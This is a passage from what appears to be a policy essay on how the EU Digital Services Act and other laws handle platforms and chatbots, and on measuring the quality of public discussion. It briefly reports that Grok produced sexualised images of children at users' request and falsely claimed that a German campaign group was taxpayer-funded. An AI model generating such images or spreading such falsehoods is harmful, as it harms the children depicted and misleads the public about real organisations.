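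The case closest to Habermas's concerns is Romania's. In late 2024 a far-right outsider, Călin Georgescu, came first in the opening round of the presidential election after a surge of support on TikTok, and the Constitutional Court annulled the vote. The Diplomat Bucharest's *European Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on Romanian election risks* (2024) reports that the Commission's investigation covers TikTok's recommender systems and the risk that coordinated accounts manipulate them. The law sets no deadline for such a case. More than a year later, the Commission was still collecting data, according to Romania Insider's *European Commission still investigating TikTok’s interference in Romania’s cancelled 2024 elections* (2026). Two Romanian members of the European Parliament called the Commission's slowness "a danger to democracy".

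The Commission has sent TikTok five sets of preliminary findings on other subjects: its register of advertisements, researchers' access to data, addictive design, the accounts of minors and, most recently, the "rabbit hole effect" of its recommender (European Commission, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*). The last finding is about ranking, but the harm at issue is the exposure of children and vulnerable users to harmful content. TikTok called the finding "fundamentally inaccurate", according to Euronews' *EU tells TikTok to change 'harmful' feed over 'rabbit hole effect'* (2026).

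In *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, Sarah K (2026) also singles out children's safety and addictive design. Regulators have good reason to start there, since few people dispute that a feed should not push self-harm at a child. But this leaves the Act's clause on civic discourse largely untested.

X users had Grok undress people in photographs, and Grok produced at least 23,000 sexualised images of children. In *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, Vergnolle (2026) doubts that the European Commission can deal with content whose harm people dispute if it cannot enforce the Act effectively in this case.

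### Which chatbots the Act covers

Grok comes under the Digital Services Act because X built it into a platform that the European Commission already supervised. Google's AI summaries are similarly part of its search engine. ChatGPT is the only chatbot on the Commission's list in its own right. The Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act* (31 August 2026) classes it as a very large search engine and gives OpenAI until January 2027 to comply.

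The classification leaves it unclear whether OpenAI's duties cover all of ChatGPT, which the Commission calls a "hybrid service". Vermeulen and Lemoine explain that the 159.1 million users who brought ChatGPT over the threshold use its search function, while most people know it through the ordinary chat, which need not search the web. A person who asks whether landlords can pass on a land tax might get an answer from a web search or from the model alone. Vermeulen and Lemoine think the chat function may count as a "related system", whose risks the company must also assess. Either way, they think the assessment should cover how ChatGPT selects, ranks and cites its sources, because this affects whether readers find the publishers.

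### A newsagent, a newspaper or a telephone company

Germany's Interstate Media Treaty of 2020 regulates publishers' visibility on services that gather, select and present other people's journalism, such as search engines and social networks with at least a million users a month in Germany. These services must publish the main criteria they use to select and rank content. They may not discriminate against journalistic offerings over whose visibility they have especially strong influence. A service discriminates if it systematically departs from its published criteria without good reason, or if the criteria themselves unfairly hinder certain publishers.

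The regulators can usually act only when a publisher complains, and publishers can rarely see what has happened to their articles. A platform that demotes all news equally under a published rule might also comply. Chatbots fit the definition awkwardly because they rewrite several articles instead of presenting one.

A dispute from the same period shows why public-sphere infrastructure needs independence from both the state and the market. In November 2020 Germany's health ministry and Google announced that Google would display text from the ministry's health portal in prominent boxes beside its search results. NetDoktor, a commercial health site, sued. In February 2021 a Munich court stopped the arrangement under competition law and noted the risk to the diversity of media and opinion. The ruling prevented a government and a dominant company from deciding together whose health advice people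 would see first, although Habermas calls competition law the wrong way to regulate platforms and it doesn't address false news.

In the United States, Texas passed a law in 2021 that barred the largest platforms from removing or demoting posts because of their viewpoint. A Florida law of the same year barred them, among other things, from suppressing journalistic organisations because of what they published. The states compared platforms to telephone companies, which must carry everybody's calls. NetChoice, a trade association, compared them to newspapers. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not examined everything the laws covered. But Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that a company that compiles a feed according to its own content rules is expressing itself, and that the government may not interfere merely to achieve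 a better balance of views. A rule like Germany's would probably fail there for this reason.

The majority did not rule on feeds whose software responds only to how users behave, without applying any of the company's own standards. The part of X's ranking that adds up predicted reactions comes close to this, so the kind of feed that gives Habermas most cause for concern may also have the weakest claim to protection.

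If curation is the company's own speech, the company might also be liable for it. Since 1996, American law has protected online services from liability for what other people post on them. In August 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that this protection did not cover TikTok's recommendations, in a case brought by the mother of a ten-year-old girl who died after attempting a choking challenge she had seen there. The judges relied on *Moody*, reasoning that the recommendations were TikTok's own expression. The following year, another appeals court ruled that the protection did cover Facebook's feed.

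Courts have found it easier to treat chatbot companies as speakers. In September 2025 a Hamburg court issued an interim order against xAI after Grok falsely claimed that Campact, a German campaigning organisation, was funded by taxpayers. In May 2025 a Florida judge hearing a lawsuit over a boy's suicide was not yet prepared to treat a chatbot's output as constitutionally protected speech. The two rulings suggest that a chatbot company could be liable for its output as a newspaper is, without having all of a newspaper's legal protections for speech.

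### Measuring the six conditions

None of these laws requires a company to show how well public discussion works on its service. Patberg (2025), in *What is Social Media’s Place in Democracy?*, criticises reformers for designing better platforms before settling what role platforms should play in a democracy, and notes that Habermas leaves open what his "constitutional imperative" would require. The six conditions are one possible answer, and the table turns each into something a person could count.

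| Condition | What to count | Data needed | Who could obtain them |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open access | Strangers who see a political post by a little-known author; political questions a chatbot refuses, by language | Views by followers and non-followers; test questions | Platforms and approved researchers; anyone |
| Disregard of status | Change in a post's score when only the author changes; change in an answer when only the user's description changes | A working copy of the ranking model; paired test questions | The company, its auditor and the Commission; anyone |
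| Shared topics | Chance that two voters from opposing camps have both met the same pending decision | What a random sample of users saw or asked about | Companies and approved researchers; volunteers who share their own records |
| Answerable speakers | People who saw a withdrawn claim and later saw the correction; answers that repeat an error a month after the company admits it | Viewing records; repeated test questions | Platforms and approved researchers; anyone |
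| Independence | Changes to ranking or instructions for which the company discloses the date, the reason and who asked | Internal records and correspondence | The Commission and courts |
| Opinion that is the public's and reaches power | Posts behind a political demand that come from distinct real people; official replies to it | Account records; parliamentary records | Platforms; anyone |

A platform that reports only the share of all users who have seen a topic can hide differences between political camps. Suppose half of users are left-wing and half are right-wing, and 60 per cent of all users have seen something about a pensions bill. If the figure is 60 per cent in both camps, the chance that a left-wing and a right-wing user picked at random have both seen it is 0.6 × 0.6, or 36 per cent. If it is 90 per cent on the left and 30 per cent on the right, the total is still 60 per cent,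 but the chance that both have seen it falls to 0.9 × 0.3, or 27 per cent.

Outsiders can already test chatbots on several of the conditions by asking them questions, as the public broadcasters did about the news, but they cannot see what users ask. On feeds, posts are public, but nobody outside the company can rerun the ranking with a different author's name on a post.

The Digital Services Act gives researchers two routes to platform data. Researchers approved by a national regulator can request internal data to study systemic risks. AlgorithmWatch, a Berlin organisation, is using this route to investigate whether Google's AI summaries take readers away from news sites. Other researchers, including those at non-profits, can use publicly visible data. The second route has not worked well. Slaughter and May's *Commission makes preliminary finding that TikTok and Meta may have breached DSA*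 describes preliminary findings that TikTok and Meta failed to give researchers adequate access even to the numbers of likes, comments and reposts. ChatGPT will come under the same rules, but its conversations are private, so there will be little public data to collect.

Independence is the hardest condition to check from outside. After the "white genocide" episode of May 2025, xAI began publishing Grok's standing instructions. People can therefore see when the instructions change, but not when the training changes or who asked for either change.

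### Meta's risk assessments

Meta has produced four annual risk assessments for Facebook and Instagram, and a recent preliminary finding shows how the European Commission judges such documents. *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026), published on 3 December, concerns scam advertisements. Many use AI-generated or manipulated content to impersonate public figures, who appear to recommend an investment. Millions of scam advertisements had been shown billions of times in the EU. The Commission asked whether Meta had properly estimated how likely and how serious the risk was, studied the scammers' methods, and learned from one year to the next. It found that the risk had remained largely unchanged through all four reports. Meta may still contest this.

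The finding mainly concerns whether speakers are answerable. The advertisements show politicians appearing to say things they never said, and users cannot tell who paid for them. The Commission's suggestions, such as verifying advertisers and making scams easier to report, would help make speakers answerable. However, the Commission gives only the total numbers of advertisements and views. Judging whether speakers are answerable would also require knowing how many people who saw a fake endorsement later learned that it was fake. Meta could work this out from its viewing records.

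The case exposes a weakness in the procedure's independence. Meta earns money from advertisements, including fraudulent ones, and writes the assessment of the risk they pose. An outside auditor checks its work, but Meta chooses and pays the auditor. The Commission also describes accounts that scammers created automatically to post in bulk. Such accounts could be used to fake support for a political demand, so better detection would help establish whether an opinion is really the public's.

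A risk assessment of this kind is little use for judging open access, disregard of status and shared topics, however diligently it is done, because the Act asks companies to look for harm. A platform can reduce the risks to civic discourse by showing people less politics, since fewer people would then see misleading posts. By the measures in the table, the same decision would make the platform worse, because little-known authors would reach fewer strangers and opposing voters would have fewer topics in common. A coalition of civil society groups that reviewed the companies' first reports in March 2025 also complained that the reports gave few figures to show whether the safeguards worked.

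### Who decides what good discussion is

A government that measures the quality of public discussion may start to manage it, which independence from the state is meant to prevent. When the Commission opened the Romanian case, some people hinted that it was acting only because it disliked the winner of the first round. Eunews reports that officials denied this and said they did not intend to restrict free speech. They may well have been sincere, but the Commission is a political body that citizens discuss and criticise, and the Act lets it judge whether that discussion is at risk.

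Rules that make speakers identifiable help readers hold them to account, but they also help an unfriendly government threaten them. Gestrich notes that governments could not effectively control the broadsides of the sixteenth century, because they were anonymous and hawkers sold them. A weekly newspaper needed a known printer, and the printer needed a licence, so censors knew whom to threaten. The danger of government control extends beyond Europe. In July 2025 President Trump ordered federal agencies to buy only language models that were "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral, and left officials to decide which models qualified.

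The objection is decisive against any official score for how reasonable people's arguments are, because a ministry that graded citizens' posts would soon use the grades against its critics. It has less force against the measures in the table, most of which count who reached whom and what the company disclosed. Two of these measures still depend on someone's judgment. Counting corrections requires deciding which claims are false, and the safest course is to count only claims that their authors have withdrawn or that a note accepted by both camps has corrected. The other measure requires a list of pending decisions that voters should have seen. If parliament supplied the whole list, it would omit issues not yet on its agenda, such as date rape in the 1960s, so unions, petitioners and associations should be able to add to it.

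It also matters who takes the measurements. German broadcasting law has long tried to keep supervisors at a distance from the state, and in 2014 the Constitutional Court ruled that politicians and others close to the state may hold no more than a third of the seats on the supervisory bodies of ZDF, a national public broadcaster. An independent body set up this way could publish the measurements and leave fines to the Commission. It would be weaker than the Commission and even slower.

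Without public measurement, companies would keep deciding what counts as good discussion by adjusting their weights, without having to explain the result. Publication also allows rivals to check the regulator. Ordinary buyers of Necker's accounts could not verify them, but in 1787 his successor Calonne, who had seen the records, publicly disputed the figures. To do the same, researchers who distrust the Commission, or whom the Commission distrusts, would need the same access to the data as everyone else.
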